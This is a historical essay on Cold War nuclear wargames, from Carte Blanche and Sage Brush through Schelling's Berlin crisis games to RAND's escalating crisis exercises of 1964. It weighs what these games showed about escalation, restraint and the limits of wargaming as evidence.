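Accounts differ on how strongly the public reacted. The German armed forces' own account, the Bundeswehr's *History of defence planning*, describes a country in shock. *Kampf dem Atomtod*, a German work on the opposition to nuclear weapons, reports that the exercise drew surprisingly little public response despite the press coverage. Horne's *Reluctant German Soldiers*, a 1955 report for The Spectator, found that most German military commentators thought their country would have "simply ceased to exist".

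Horne also thought that enthusiasm for rearmament had fallen further. The number of volunteers for the new army had risen only from 140,000 to 150,000 in just under a year, but most of that period came before Carte Blanche. Besides the exercise, Horne blamed memories of 1945, news about the hydrogen bomb and the prospect of poor pay. There is fairly good evidence that the exercise alarmed commentators, but weaker evidence that it changed many ordinary people's minds.

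Carte Blanche did revive interest in a rival plan. Colonel Bogislaw von Bonin had lost his post in the West German defence ministry that March, after his proposal to stop a Soviet attack with conventional weapons was published. He wanted 150,000 men in mobile anti-tank units to hold a belt thirty miles deep along the border with East Germany, with a militia behind them and the allied armies west of the Rhine. Horne reported that some Germans thought Carte Blanche partly vindicated him. By then Bonin himself was thoroughly discredited, but his principle that Germany must not become the great powers' nuclear battlefield was harder to dismiss.

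### Sage Brush and the missing fallout

The US Army held its own large exercise, Sage Brush, in Louisiana from 31 October to 15 December 1955, with more than 100,000 soldiers. Stephen F. Austin State University describes it as the first manoeuvre in which army units, air force units and a force playing the enemy all took part in simulated atomic attacks. The equipment included a 280-millimetre cannon that could fire an atomic shell more than 20 miles. It is unclear how many simulated weapons the two sides used.

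The umpires did not count casualties from fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion near the ground spreads downwind. According to *The Airborne Mafia*, commanders therefore used their imaginary atomic weapons indiscriminately. As in the RAND mathematicians' game, the rules made some nuclear attacks look less harmful than they would have been. Commanders in Sage Brush may also have fired freely because they were there to practise with atomic weapons, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what they would have done in a war.

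Any death toll from Sage Brush would be too low for the same reason. Army planners overlooked the same problem for their own troops, whom they expected to drive through the site of a nuclear explosion if necessary. During Desert Rock VI, a set of exercises around real nuclear tests in Nevada in 1955, an armoured force waited 3,000 metres from a 30-kiloton explosion and advanced towards it within minutes. It turned away 900 metres from the centre because its radiation meters showed dangerous levels. The test showed in one morning that the planners' assumption was wrong, while Sage Brush's umpires left it unchallenged for six weeks.

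The army concluded from Sage Brush that units on an atomic battlefield had to be mobile, and it later adopted the "pentomic" division, which had five dispersed battle groups. This design may have been a reasonable way to help soldiers survive a nuclear strike, but it did not protect the civilians living between the battle groups.

### Zuckerman's war games

Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist who had studied the effects of bombing in the Second World War, became chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence in 1960. He examined plans for a nuclear war in Europe by playing them out. He later described the results in an interview with WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster. NATO would fire, say, six nuclear artillery shells, and the Russians would reply in kind. After a few such exchanges, the whole region was devastated and useless to either army, and the operation stalled or escalated.

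Zuckerman also explained that the fighting would be hard to contain because armies attack roads, railways and ports far behind the front to stop enemy reinforcements from reaching it. He compared this to armies fighting over an area no bigger than Greater London while their missiles destroyed Bristol and possibly Edinburgh.

He also doubted that soldiers could tell how large a bomb had hit them, since no team of physicists would rush onto the battlefield to establish whether it had been 5, 10 or 100 kilotons. Headquarters would hear only that the enemy was using nuclear weapons, and would reply with something bigger. Gavin's tacit agreement to keep to low yields could work only if each side could see that the other was complying, and Zuckerman thought neither could.

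*Judgment and control in modern warfare* (Zuckerman, 1962) brought the argument to American readers in the January issue of Foreign Affairs. In Zuckerman's papers, the article is filed with "Limitations to human judgment and control", a paper written for SHAPEX 61, a meeting at NATO's military headquarters. The article got some attention in Washington. *What price glory in computer war?* (Washington Post, 1962) reported that some presidential advisers were "impressed" and that officials were discussing the role of machines in controlling a future war.

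Zuckerman told WGBH that he knew of no war game with nuclear weapons that showed either side could win by using them. His testimony is strong evidence about damage, which he had spent years measuring, but weaker evidence about escalation, because he assumed the Russians would reply in kind. He recalled that his wartime experience had quickly convinced him that a nuclear battle would get out of hand. A separate Red team, free to stop or offer terms, might have confirmed or contradicted that expectation.

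### How a wrong estimate of damage changes a prediction

Carte Blanche showed that the estimated harm from defending West Germany with nuclear weapons was wrong. The organisers had settled the course of the war beforehand, so nobody in the exercise refused an order to fire, proposed a ceasefire or jumped from one bomb to a hundred. In RAND's free-form game, by contrast, the surprise was how cautiously people acted.

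A wrong value can still overturn a theory's prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a West German government rates Soviet occupation at −50. If it rates a successful nuclear defence at −20 because of the damage, it should fight. If it rates that defence at −70, it should give way, even though its aims and reasoning are the same. Soviet leaders who know that it expects the greater damage then have less reason to believe it would allow the defence to begin.

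This sort of error is the easiest to fix, since a modeller can replace 20 with 70 and keep everything else. A modeller can also find it without a wargame. A map, a population table and a reasonable estimate of blast effects would have given much the same answer, as Jim Lipp's earlier calculation at RAND had suggested. Carte Blanche mattered mostly because NATO officers produced the numbers themselves and the numbers became public.

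### The replies, and how far doctrine changed

Kissinger responded to Carte Blanche by arguing that cities and airfields would no longer be the most suitable targets, because missiles and vertical take-off aircraft would make air bases unimportant. If he was right, the exercise had simulated the wrong kind of war. But NATO relied on airfields in 1955, and no air force had vertical take-off combat aircraft in service when he wrote. The army's plans also weakened his argument, because its scattered battle groups would need supplies by air. Gavin thought that even 20,000 aircraft might not be enough for the army, and every landing strip among the battle groups would have been a tempting target.

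Kissinger also thought very high yields unlikely, since each side would have troops in the other's territory. But Carte Blanche had reached its casualty totals with bombs of only 15 kilotons. Even smaller weapons would have reduced the damage somewhat. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a 1-kiloton bomb wrecks about a sixth of the area that a 15-kiloton bomb does. Much of that reduction is lost if commanders fire six times as many bombs to cover the same ground.

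The deterrence argument is harder to dismiss. General Maxwell Taylor, the army's chief of staff, argued that small nuclear weapons would help the United States avoid a general nuclear war, and a defender of the doctrine could say that a terrible toll in an exercise gave Soviet leaders a reason not to invade. But this argument conflicts with the promise of a tolerable war. Many Europeans did not want a war to stay limited. Zuckerman explained that they wanted the United States to be as exposed to Soviet attack as they were, so that it could not stay out of a war that destroyed them. The danger of escalation was part of what made the American promise to defend them believable.

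Soviet behaviour gave little support to the idea of a tacit agreement. According to IDA, an American defence research institute, US intelligence found that in Warsaw Pact exercises between 1961 and 1970, the Pact always began using nuclear weapons at the same point as NATO did, most often within the first two days. IDA reads the exercises as evidence that Soviet commanders meant to strike first and on a large scale. But these were exercises too, and the timing may match partly because Soviet planners copied NATO's.

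Doctrine changed slowly, and the casualty figures were not the main reason it changed. In 1957 eighteen leading West German scientists publicly opposed giving their army tactical nuclear weapons, a step Chancellor Adenauer's government was still considering. NATO's exercise Sidestep in the autumn of 1959 again assumed a nuclear war in Central Europe. The University of Toronto's *Exercise Sidestep, 1959* records that the exercise left NATO's secretary general, Paul-Henri Spaak, with questions about troop deployments, headquarters and what to do about refugees.

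The US Army never settled on a doctrine for atomic warfare. Its staff college submitted a draft of a new main manual in 1958, but the army's training command sent it back for complete revision. In the early 1960s, as the Kennedy administration turned to "flexible response", which gave conventional forces a larger role, the army abandoned the pentomic division without having worked out how to supply it. The nuclear weapons stayed in Europe, and American officials encountered the same finding about the damage in the 1983 wargame Proud Prophet.

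## Crisis games that would not escalate, 1958–1972

Soon after RAND's social scientists stopped playing their Cold War game, Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), adopted the free-form method and built crises into it. Thomas Schelling of Harvard joined him and then introduced the method to the government. Both men wanted to see how a crisis might escalate, but the players usually would not fight.

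### POLEX at MIT

The games sometimes called Harvard's were largely Schelling's work at MIT and for the government. Bloomfield held the first two political exercises, POLEX I and POLEX II, at MIT's Endicott House in Dedham, Massachusetts. Harvard's Center for International Affairs helped plan only the second.

In POLEX I, held in September 1958, senior scholars and officials spent three days playing out a coup against the government of Poland. They formed ten teams, some of which represented groups of African, Asian or Latin American countries because the organisers expected the dispute to reach the United Nations. The crisis did not lead to war, although its location on the line between the two blocs seemed likely to force one side to act. Bloomfield concluded that such a crisis need not end in hostilities if the teams try faithfully to do what their governments would do. Having ten teams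 and a United Nations debate probably also helped, because it gave the players many options besides fighting.

*The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) describes a second game that left less room for diplomacy. POLEX II ran from 14 to 17 September 1960 and had only two teams, Red and Blue, with seven people each. The players faced a revolt against a pro-Western government in a poor country. The rebels wanted to end corruption and foreign interference. Their leader had asked the American ambassador for support but had not received it, and the Soviet Union backed the rebels as soon as the fighting started. As in RAND's free-form game, Red had to follow probable Soviet behaviour, while Blue could choose its own strategy. Each team had a military adviser who could quickly estimate the course of any fighting, so the game could continue after shooting began.

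The organisers wanted to study a military confrontation, but both teams kept avoiding one. After the third of the four moves, Control advanced the clock by thirty days overnight and told both teams that their positions had eroded so badly that they had to consider sending in their own forces. The game ended in hostilities. One umpire said Control had accelerated the crisis rather than invented it, since the same thing might have happened over a longer game. But some players thought such a crisis would take far more than thirty days to develop. The first three moves are better evidence than the last of how the players wanted to behave.

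The teams in POLEX II had no direct contact and often misunderstood each other. Bloomfield considered these misunderstandings one of the most intriguing results. One player was struck by how long a team could pursue a strategy that its enemy did not understand. Graduated pressure depends on the enemy understanding each step, so the misunderstandings cast some doubt on it, although nobody in POLEX II was trying to test it.

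### The Berlin games of September 1961

In the limited-war games Schelling had seen at RAND, the designers decided in advance which weapons the players could use. He objected that such games could not show how two sides settle on a limit. He thought the two sides in the Korean War had discovered the limits by fighting. He wanted a game in which nothing was forbidden, so that any restraint would have to come from the players.

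Schelling's recollections come mainly from a discussion at Harvard on 22 November 1988. Alan Ferguson, an economist who had built the Berlin games with him at RAND, also took part. *Living in the Question?* (Gould 2003) includes the transcript, along with others on the Berlin crisis. In June 1961, Khrushchev gave the Western powers until the end of the year to settle the status of Berlin. On 4 July, Schelling had dinner in Washington with Charles Hitch, a former RAND economist at the Pentagon, and Walt Rostow, a White House adviser who had been at POLEX II. They suggested a game about the dispute, and Schelling and Ferguson spent the summer preparing one.

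East Germany began closing the border in Berlin on 13 August. Nine days later, Paul Nitze sent the plan for the game, *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation* (1961), to possible players. Nitze ran the Pentagon's office of international security affairs, which was paying for the game. He thought news of it could do serious harm during a real crisis, so it had a cover name, "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning". The Red and Blue teams would have four members each, from the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department. The CIA and RAND would help staff Control.

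Nitze's list of proposed players included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state; Henry Kissinger; and Jeffrey Kitchen, who had played for Blue in RAND's last political game in 1956. The list does not show who came. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming research at Stanford's Hoover Institution, names Kissinger as a player. Schelling remembered Carl Kaysen of the White House taking part, and said that most players were at about the level of deputy assistant secretary.

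The scenario would begin with a military step imminent or already under way. In each of the first four sessions, each team would write a "strategy" listing what it would do at once, what it would do later whatever the other side did, what it expected from the other side, and how it would respond to each possibility. Control would combine the two strategies in the usual way and could add accidents or the actions of other countries. In the fifth session, Red, Blue and Control would each use both teams' papers to estimate separately how the crisis was likely to end. Everyone would discuss the game in the sixth.

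The teams were supposed to find the best strategy consistent with each side's objectives, rather than imitate the Soviet or American government. The aim was to explore what each side could do, whether or not it would. Red's caution therefore showed what a few well-informed Americans considered wise for a government in the Soviet position, and was never meant as a forecast of Soviet behaviour. That is closer to what a formal model of rational players describes, but Red had no table of payoffs, and its members had to decide for themselves how much Berlin was worth.

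The planners did not expect the game to predict the outcome of the crisis or to test a policy, because too much in it was arbitrary and one game could not prove much. They also warned that Control would have to speed up events to fit a crisis into a weekend.

There were two Berlin games at Camp David, the president's retreat in Maryland, from 8 to 11 September and from 29 September to 1 October. The archive entry for the first, *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961), lists four moves and two teams of about four. This matches Nitze's plan, but Schelling remembered teams of five to eight. The file also holds a memorandum on the second game, and a Hoover Institution catalogue description lists both teams' papers for the third and fourth moves. The first game's design and later moves are reasonably well documented, but the best-known claims about how the players behaved come from what two organisers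 remembered twenty-seven years later.

### The fight that would not start

Ferguson told the Harvard group that the most striking result was "our inability to get a fight started". Schelling agreed, and said they would have had to send everyone home at noon on Saturday if Control had not arranged misunderstandings and accidents. The players cared a great deal about the result, and he had never seen people so caught up in an imaginary situation. Each team thought its moves were very tough, but Control found them mild, and both teams agreed when they looked back.

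Schneider says that the game ended close to the status quo, with some conventional violence, no nuclear war, and both sides believing they had won. The violence is hard to reconcile with Schelling's statement that Control never got Red to take military action. The journalist Fred Kaplan, whom Gould quotes, says that Schelling wrote increasingly provocative scenarios, in which Blue flew East German refugees out of Berlin, Red shot down some of the aircraft and killed dozens of people, and riots broke out in East Berlin. If Control wrote those events, that could explain the discrepancy, because people could die in the story without either team choosing to kill anyone. The surviving papers for the last two moves should show how much of the violence the teams ordered themselves.

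The ending also differs from the simple model of brinkmanship, in which one side has to give way. According to Ferguson, the main tactic on both sides in the Berlin games was not to give up. A team could stay where it was, do something mild, and leave the other side unsure what would follow. A model with only two moves leaves out this option, which allowed both sides to avoid disaster without either losing.

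Ferguson noticed that the United States' clear lead in strategic weapons did not make Blue any less inhibited than Red. He thought the players feared that a step too far would start a rapid escalation with no obvious end, and he recalled no discussion of whether to use a nuclear weapon. He took this as evidence that deterrence worked. It does support the basic theory of deterrence, but it contradicts the expectation that a crisis over Berlin would be hard to stop.

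Schelling guessed that the games would probably have produced "some conflagration" if the organisers had declared nuclear weapons non-existent. A second set of players could have tested this by playing the same scenario without nuclear weapons. A war in that version would have been much stronger evidence for deterrence than peace in the original.

He also said that the players were afraid of a million deaths, and that twenty or thirty million would not have changed how they acted. A model that treats the harm of a disaster as proportional to the number of deaths would predict a large change. In the earlier worked example, the challenger's limit was a risk of about 9 percent, and it falls to about 1 percent if the disaster is ten times worse. Players who regard both outcomes as intolerable will stop at about the same point in either case.

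### How mild moves hid tough plans

Schelling explained part of the restraint in a 1987 book chapter on the role of war games, which Gould quotes at length. Some members of a team are usually bolder than others. When the bolder members want a harsh step and the others object, the team often compromises by agreeing to take it next time, or only if the enemy does something worse. Meanwhile, the team's milder decisions take effect at once.

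Suppose, with invented numbers, that toughness runs from 0 to 10. Blue decides to send a convoy towards Berlin, which rates 2, and to attack any troops who block it, which rates 8. Blue's members think of their plan as about a 5 and expect Red to see it that way. But Red sees only the convoy, so it concludes that Blue is fairly relaxed and that it doesn't need to respond boldly. Red has made the same kind of compromise, so Blue sees a mild opponent too. Each side's belief that the other is being moderate then helps to keep both moderate.

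The teams misread each other and the crisis became calmer, although most theories of crisis treat misreading the enemy as a danger. Any model that treats each side as a single decision-maker whose signals arrive as intended leaves out this process. Misreading would not always calm a crisis, though. If Red had blocked the convoy without knowing about the second half of Blue's plan, the attack would have come as a complete surprise.

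Ashton Carter, a defence specialist at the Harvard discussion, objected that the mechanism depends on both sides behaving this way. An opponent like Hitler would make its toughest moves first and keep going until somebody called its bluff. Carter thought Americans had in effect been playing Americans. Schelling replied that when people such as Nitze or Admiral Anderson played Red, they played as they thought a wise Soviet leader would. Their caution showed that they did not expect the Soviet Union to be as bold as officials made it sound in speeches.

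That reply is evidence about the officials, but it does not answer Carter. One participant asked whether the organisers could have told Red that it would lose the game unless it got the Americans out of Berlin. Schelling thought sensible people would not believe in a scoring system that made Berlin worth risking the Soviet Union's destruction. So the game never tested a Soviet leadership with more ambitious aims.

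Soviet testimony gives the players some support. In February 1989, Khrushchev's son Sergei told the same Harvard group that his father used nuclear threats to apply pressure but never considered using force. When American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin in late October 1961, about four weeks after the second game, Khrushchev had the Soviet tanks moved into side streets because he expected the Americans would not move first. By this account, the Americans then withdrew as well. Sergei may well have been generous to his father, but the confrontation did end much as the games had, with a show of firmness and no shooting.

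### Idle bombers and disputed stages

Schelling had described these games two years earlier in GBH's *Interview with Thomas Schelling, 1986*, recorded on 4 March that year for a television series. He said the first game was meant to study the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's nuclear bombers. The organisers assumed that a war over Berlin would go nuclear so quickly that the important decisions would be made there rather than in Europe. Over many games, almost nothing happened at SAC headquarters, because the wars rarely came near any use of nuclear weapons.

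According to the later Harvard transcript, the organisers prepared by asking SAC operations officers in Omaha whether they would launch their bombers on a warning that might be false. One said they never would. The organisers also asked whether it would make sense to launch only part of the force, such as every odd-numbered aircraft. Events in Europe then dominated the games so much that Schelling and Ferguson almost forgot what they had set out to study.

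According to the GBH interview, Control tried hard to provoke aggressive moves by feeding the teams false information about each other, but this rarely worked. These attempts tested the assumption that accidents and false reports would push frightened people into overreacting. Schelling's theory of brinkmanship relies on something similar, since a threat to lose control works only if people believe that control can be lost. The players seemed to believe it, and they avoided tough moves because they feared where these might lead. Yet they stayed calm when Control introduced accidents. Brinkmanship can therefore frighten people even if the danger is smaller than they think.

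Schelling's first explanation for this was that senior American officials were cautious and would not do something in a game that they would consider reckless in real life. They also expected Soviet leaders to be equally cautious. His second was a strong tradition that American and Soviet soldiers should never shoot at each other, so Red preferred to confront the Americans with East German troops. The escalation theorists had argued mostly about the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, but these players were stopping earlier, before American and Soviet troops fired on each other.

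The scenarios often began with an uprising in East Germany, after which Soviet troops would move to take over Berlin. The city held about 7,000 American soldiers and 5,000 or 6,000 British and French. Blue might send a column there along the motorway with orders to keep moving, remove obstacles and fire only if fired upon. The aim was to leave the next dangerous move to the other side.

In these confrontations, speed often mattered more than the size of the force. A platoon might be enough if it arrived within twenty-four hours. After that, Blue would need a company, and if no company was ready within seventy-two hours, it would need something larger. An escalation ladder ranks moves by severity and takes little account of timing. But if Schelling was right, a move that was enough at first could become inadequate within days, and a government that waited in order to seem moderate might have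 to use more force later.

He particularly enjoyed the result of a game that American, British, French and German officials played together. Their governments had agreed that a crisis would go through three stages, and had decided in advance what to do in each. The game was meant to test how much this would help. After about two and a half days, everyone agreed that the procedure had mainly led them to debate which stage they had reached instead of what to do next. People who had opposed an action now argued that the conditions for it did not yet exist.

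That result contradicts the idea that governments on an escalation ladder know which rung they are on. It also weakens the case for deciding on a response in advance, because a commitment to act when a condition is met constrains people very little if they also judge whether it has been met.

### What the games influenced, and the hotline story

Some players thought the games had prepared them for real crises. During the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official whom Nitze had proposed as an alternate for the first Berlin game, said that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". The remark is good evidence that officials took the games seriously, but weaker evidence that the games predicted how people behave, because some of those handling the real crisis had practised caution in such games a year earlier.

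Schelling believed that much of what came out of the games reached the State Department and probably the White House. His main example was his own paper on nuclear risk in Europe, which circulated so widely that people called it something like a "McNamara Bible". He saw its influence in McNamara's 1962 speech at Ann Arbor, especially on the need for central control of nuclear weapons. But according to Gould, Schelling had written the paper in early July 1961, two months before the first Berlin game. The paper's argument therefore cannot have come from the games.

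Another story, which is unconfirmed, is that the hotline, the direct link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, came out of one of these games. The games could have suggested the idea, since the teams communicated through Control and often misread each other, but so could the slow exchange of messages between the two governments during the Cuban missile crisis. Neither Schelling nor Ferguson mentioned the hotline in 1988, even when asked whether they had briefed anyone on the lessons. Confirming the story would take a document from the time that connects the hotline to a particular game.

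### Restraint across 26 games

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) collected the records of 26 American political-military wargames held between 1958 and 1972, including some of the Pentagon's games about Vietnam. These records provide much broader evidence than the memories of two organisers. Blue's opponent had nuclear weapons in only some of the games. The players generally decided against launching nuclear attacks.

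Pauly then looked at the reasons players gave, often in discussions after a game, for holding back. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports how many games each reason came up in. Fear of retaliation or escalation, which Pauly calls deterrence, came up in twelve games, doubts that nuclear weapons were of practical use in nine, and concern for reputation in eight. Players worried about setting a precedent in one game and raised ethical objections in three, although Ludvik later gives the number for ethics as two. A game could count toward more than one reason.

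These counts go against the idea of a nuclear "taboo", a moral prohibition so strong that leaders hardly consider breaking it. Ludvik takes the near absence of ethical argument as a sign that most policymakers did not share such a taboo. But officials may have kept moral objections to themselves, as Emery suggested of the players at RAND. Pauly counted only what people were willing to say in front of colleagues, so the counts cannot show whether most policymakers shared the taboo.

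The most revealing case may be DETEX, another of Bloomfield's games. Its designers tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive as possible and to minimise the risk of using them, conditions close to those Kissinger and the army's planners had asked for. The players still could not find a use for the weapons, and a participant reported that the American team never saw how nuclear bombing could deter further attack. DETEX is only one game, but because its design favoured nuclear use, its result is more informative than those of several games in which nobody had a reason to consider nuclear weapons.

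Ludvik's main criticism is that readers cannot tell how many of the 26 games were like that. Pauly's appendix, for instance, describes POLEX I only as a crisis in Poland. If the game resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stood by, it would be no surprise that nobody used a nuclear weapon. Bloomfield describes a coup in Warsaw and a debate at the United Nations, which suggests that the game was closer to Hungary than to a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc. Counting it as a case of nuclear restraint therefore makes the total look more impressive than it is.

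Ludvik also disputes roughly a quarter of Pauly's decisions about which reason a statement expressed. After EPSILON, a 1972 game, players said they had seen no real role for nuclear weapons in such a limited conflict, and that nobody could assure them a war would not escalate after nuclear use. Pauly counted this as deterrence, but Ludvik thinks the first half is about practicality. Pauly coded the DETEX statement as ambiguous, although it also seems to be about whether the weapons would work. Recoding such cases as practicality would raise its count and could change which reason looks most important, but would not change the general pattern of restraint.

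The overlap between players' reasons for not using nuclear weapons makes the effect of each reason harder to judge. Players gave deterrence as their only reason in five games and practicality as their only reason in one, a 1964 Vietnam game. Reputation, precedent and ethics never appeared alone. Ludvik concludes that only deterrence and, to a limited degree, practicality can be shown to prevent nuclear use on their own. A modeler using these records could justify including fear of retaliation, but would have little basis for weighting concern for reputation.

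Pauly found that undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s were much less cautious than the officials. This is probably the most important result for anyone who uses games to study leaders. Ludvik takes it as a warning against using surveys of the public to explain what governments do, and the same warning applies to games played by students.

But the officials may have been cautious partly because they were playing in front of colleagues. Schelling recalled that the Berlin players felt their pride, and sometimes their professional reputations, depended on handling the crisis well. He never wanted a president to play, because a president would be wondering how he looked to everyone else. Students had no such careers to protect, so comparing the two groups cannot show how much of the officials' caution came from what they knew about nuclear war and how much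 from wanting to seem responsible.

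## RAND's escalating crisis games and the 1964 dispute over what games prove

Schelling's crisis games usually stayed calm, but three games that RAND had played for the US Air Force by the summer of 1964 escalated quickly. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin 1964) explains how the teams reasoned as they escalated. The crises were set in Europe between 1966 and 1969, and the players could fight a limited war with conventional or tactical nuclear weapons, or a general war. The paper is about method and leaves the course of each crisis to later reports, so it does not say how far each war went or whether anyone used a nuclear weapon.

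Jones, the RAND analyst who later wrote *On Free-Form Gaming*, designed all three. The participants included Daniel Ellsberg, Robert Levine and Olaf Helmer. Levine argued that same year that games like these had little value as evidence. Helmer had helped design the RAND mathematicians' rigid game a decade earlier.

### Three games and their repairs

The North Flank Exercise involved seventeen people over about a month, but the play took only two afternoons. Blue and Red had five players each, and Blue spoke for Norway as well as the United States. Each team had about an hour to agree on its plans. Then everyone met in one room, where the teams revealed their plans to each other and Control ruled on what had happened. The teams then went away to plan again.

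An hour was too short for five people with different views and no clear leader. Each side's next plan was supposed to be secret, but the people writing it had just heard the enemy explain its thinking. There was no good way to represent diplomacy. Averch and Lavin's most serious complaint was that the discussion drifted from how leaders would decide to use their forces to how well those forces would perform.

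For the Central Front Exercise, the organisers kept the teams apart and extended play to five successive mornings. Each team's captain had to get a single decision from the team, usually by a vote. A member of Control sat in each room, wrote down the arguments, including the losing minority's, and spoke for that side's allies. The teams could now message each other, though Control read every message and could refuse to deliver it. The players disliked being held to their plans whenever Control moved the clock forward more than a little, because a real government would have kept revising its plans as news came in.

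The South Flank Exercise lasted two weeks. Blue and Red met on alternate mornings, so each could respond to the other's latest move and look things up in between. The organisers also split Blue into two pairs. A president and a secretary of state made the decisions, while a secretary of defense and a chief of staff advised them and planned military moves. The pairs could communicate only in writing, through Control, or in formal meetings with a member of Control present.

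Averch and Lavin liked this version best, but the military pair learned about Red only through Control and their own political leaders, and the political pair could not get military facts quickly enough. A year later, *Dilemmas in the Politico-Military Conduct of Escalating Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1965) reported that such differences between political and military agencies led to actions that did not match decisions. Political leaders often failed to adapt their policies to what the command system could do. Mismatches between orders and actions matter most in a fast crisis, when there is little time to notice them.

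### How the crises climbed

In all three games, Blue had weaker forces than Red in the area it had publicly promised to defend. Red had already changed the status quo, or was exploiting a quarrel between two smaller countries, and Blue wanted to restore the previous situation. Blue cared mainly about what giving way would reveal about American power and will, and little about the strip of territory or the legal point about Berlin itself.

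Blue therefore refused to negotiate until Red had restored the earlier situation. It would have rejected even a complete withdrawal that Red offered in order to start talks, because regaining its position with Red's permission would have shown weakness. The border would be in the same place either way, but Blue much preferred that Red be forced to restore it rather than choose to. A formal model that attaches payoffs only to final outcomes has difficulty representing that preference.

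Blue's members disagreed about escalation more than about anything else. Some wanted what they called continuous escalation, which meant increasing their actions by the smallest possible amount. Each small step would signal Blue's intentions and test Red's at a fairly low level of violence. If one step failed, Blue could take another, and Red would have many chances to back down before its stake in the crisis had grown.

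Others objected that small steps are predictable. Red had the stronger local forces and could prepare an answer to each one. These players wanted quantum escalation, a large jump that would leave Red unable to calculate what might come next. As a compromise, the teams agreed that Blue would start with small steps and turn to large ones if those failed.

Red had a much simpler policy. It answered each Blue move with one of about the same size, or slightly smaller, a rule that Averch and Lavin call tit-for-tat. Because Blue was trying to change the situation on the ground, Red could match its moves and still present Blue as the aggressor. The rule also meant that Red did not have to predict Blue's behaviour, whereas Ellsberg's model of deterrence depends on each side estimating what the other will do.

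After a few rounds, Blue concluded that Red would match anything and that more pressure at the same level was pointless. It then jumped to a much higher level without testing Red's intentions any further. Averch and Lavin judged that Blue often applied too little pressure at low levels of escalation and too much at higher ones.

Diplomacy did little to slow escalation. A note sent without a military move looked like a sign of weakness, sometimes correctly. Each side therefore backed its notes with force, and the firmer the combination, the more willing the sender appeared to escalate. A team that waited also often lost options it wanted to keep.

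The teams also avoided ultimatums. They warned vaguely that the local fight might lead to general war, but seldom said what they would do if the other side failed to comply. Some players argued that carrying out a specific threat would prove that a team was serious. The arguments against ultimatums were that they commit the prestige of both sides, invite counter-threats and remove uncertainty that may itself deter. Those are sensible reasons, but vague threats also meant that neither side could tell what the other would do next, or what would make it stop.

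### Why matching steps told Blue so little

The escalation ladder was supposed to let governments communicate, since the reply to each small step would reveal how much the other side cared. In these games, Blue got replies to its signals, but the replies contained little information.

As an invented example, suppose each exchange of small steps adds two percentage points to the risk of disaster, and Red will yield once the risk passes 9 percent. Red will match Blue at 2, 4, 6 and 8 percent and yield at 10. Suppose the only other possibility is a Red that never yields. Both kinds of Red behave the same way in the first three exchanges, so Blue has no more reason than before to think it faces the kind that never yields. If Blue then loses patience and jumps to 20 percent, the first kind of Red yields, but it would have yielded two steps later at half the risk. The other kind keeps matching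 Blue, at a far more dangerous level.

Averch and Lavin's account suggests that Red was often closer to the first kind. It usually wanted only small political gains, and seemed willing to withdraw once it understood that Blue would accept very heavy losses. But Blue found it hard to convey that willingness, and Red's matching soon committed it to risks out of proportion to what it hoped to win. A government that compared likely losses and gains at each step would probably have dropped the rule earlier.

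The games also cast doubt on the idea that a government can gain an advantage by seeming mad. Ellsberg had given a lecture in 1959 called "The Political Uses of Madness", about Hitler's diplomacy in the 1930s. The idea was relevant to the Blue teams because, in the scenarios, each superpower could absorb a first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return. A large jump would therefore frighten Red only if Red believed that Blue might use force out of all proportion to its interests.

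Blue tried to seem irrational, but Red tended to dismiss its moves as bluff. Blue could have been more convincing if it had escalated in bigger jumps and changed what was at stake very quickly, but then the crisis might no longer have served its interests. Averch and Lavin also doubted that a democracy could keep up a deliberately irrational policy. The test was somewhat unfair, since Red's players knew that Blue consisted of RAND colleagues, who probably did not seem mad. The result also does not refute Schelling's version of brinkmanship, because a threat that events may get out of control can work between two sane governments.

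### How much of the climb the rules caused

Averch and Lavin acknowledged that their rules had produced some of the escalation. Red and Blue could communicate only through formal notes and a simulated hotline, and Control screened both. Their ambassadors could not meet privately, and neither side could suggest an idea through an agent it might later disown. In a real crisis, governments learn about each other continuously and can explore many more options before anyone is shot. Blue and Red had to use military moves to send messages that diplomats would normally have delivered.

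Control also could not play the smaller countries convincingly because it knew both sides' plans, so it usually described them as silent or wavering. The players took these descriptions seriously and acted on them, and the smaller countries helped to determine how each crisis went. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post about the history of the method, explains that Cold War crises had seemed to suit gaming partly because two adversaries mattered far more than any other state, so Control could make up what the others did.

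In the South Flank Exercise, Blue heard that an important smaller country had not answered its note, while Red heard that the same country was wavering in its loyalties. Red then told Control, the umpires, that it was willing to accept Blue's terms. Control changed the smaller country's behaviour so that the exercise could continue. So at least one of the three games does not show that the players were unable to stop a crisis, because the umpires prevented Red from settling.

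Some of the players' behaviour does have parallels outside the games. Averch and Lavin mention real crises in which American officials held back a note for fear of looking weak. They add that governments rarely offer each other a public way to save face, so the lack of such offers in the games is not necessarily a design fault. President Kennedy and his advisers had also focused as narrowly during the Cuban missile crisis as the players did.

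Soviet behaviour in the Cuban missile crisis, however, suggests that Red's behaviour in the games was unrealistic. If Khrushchev had followed tit-for-tat in 1962, he might have responded to the American blockade by putting pressure on Berlin, but he did not. Averch and Lavin could find no real crisis in which the Soviet Union had persisted as long as their Red teams did, though they thought a more confident Soviet leadership might do so in future. They left open whether a real crisis in Europe would escalate as far as the games had, but expected that it might escalate more slowly.

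The three games could easily have repeated one mistake, because they shared a designer, some players, restrictions on communication and a local disadvantage for Blue. Their similar results therefore don't amount to three independent confirmations. Averch and Lavin suggested letting members of Red and Blue talk directly while Control listened, and bringing in country specialists when a smaller state's decision became important. Playing the South Flank scenario with and without direct talks would have given some idea of how much of the escalation came from the lack of them.

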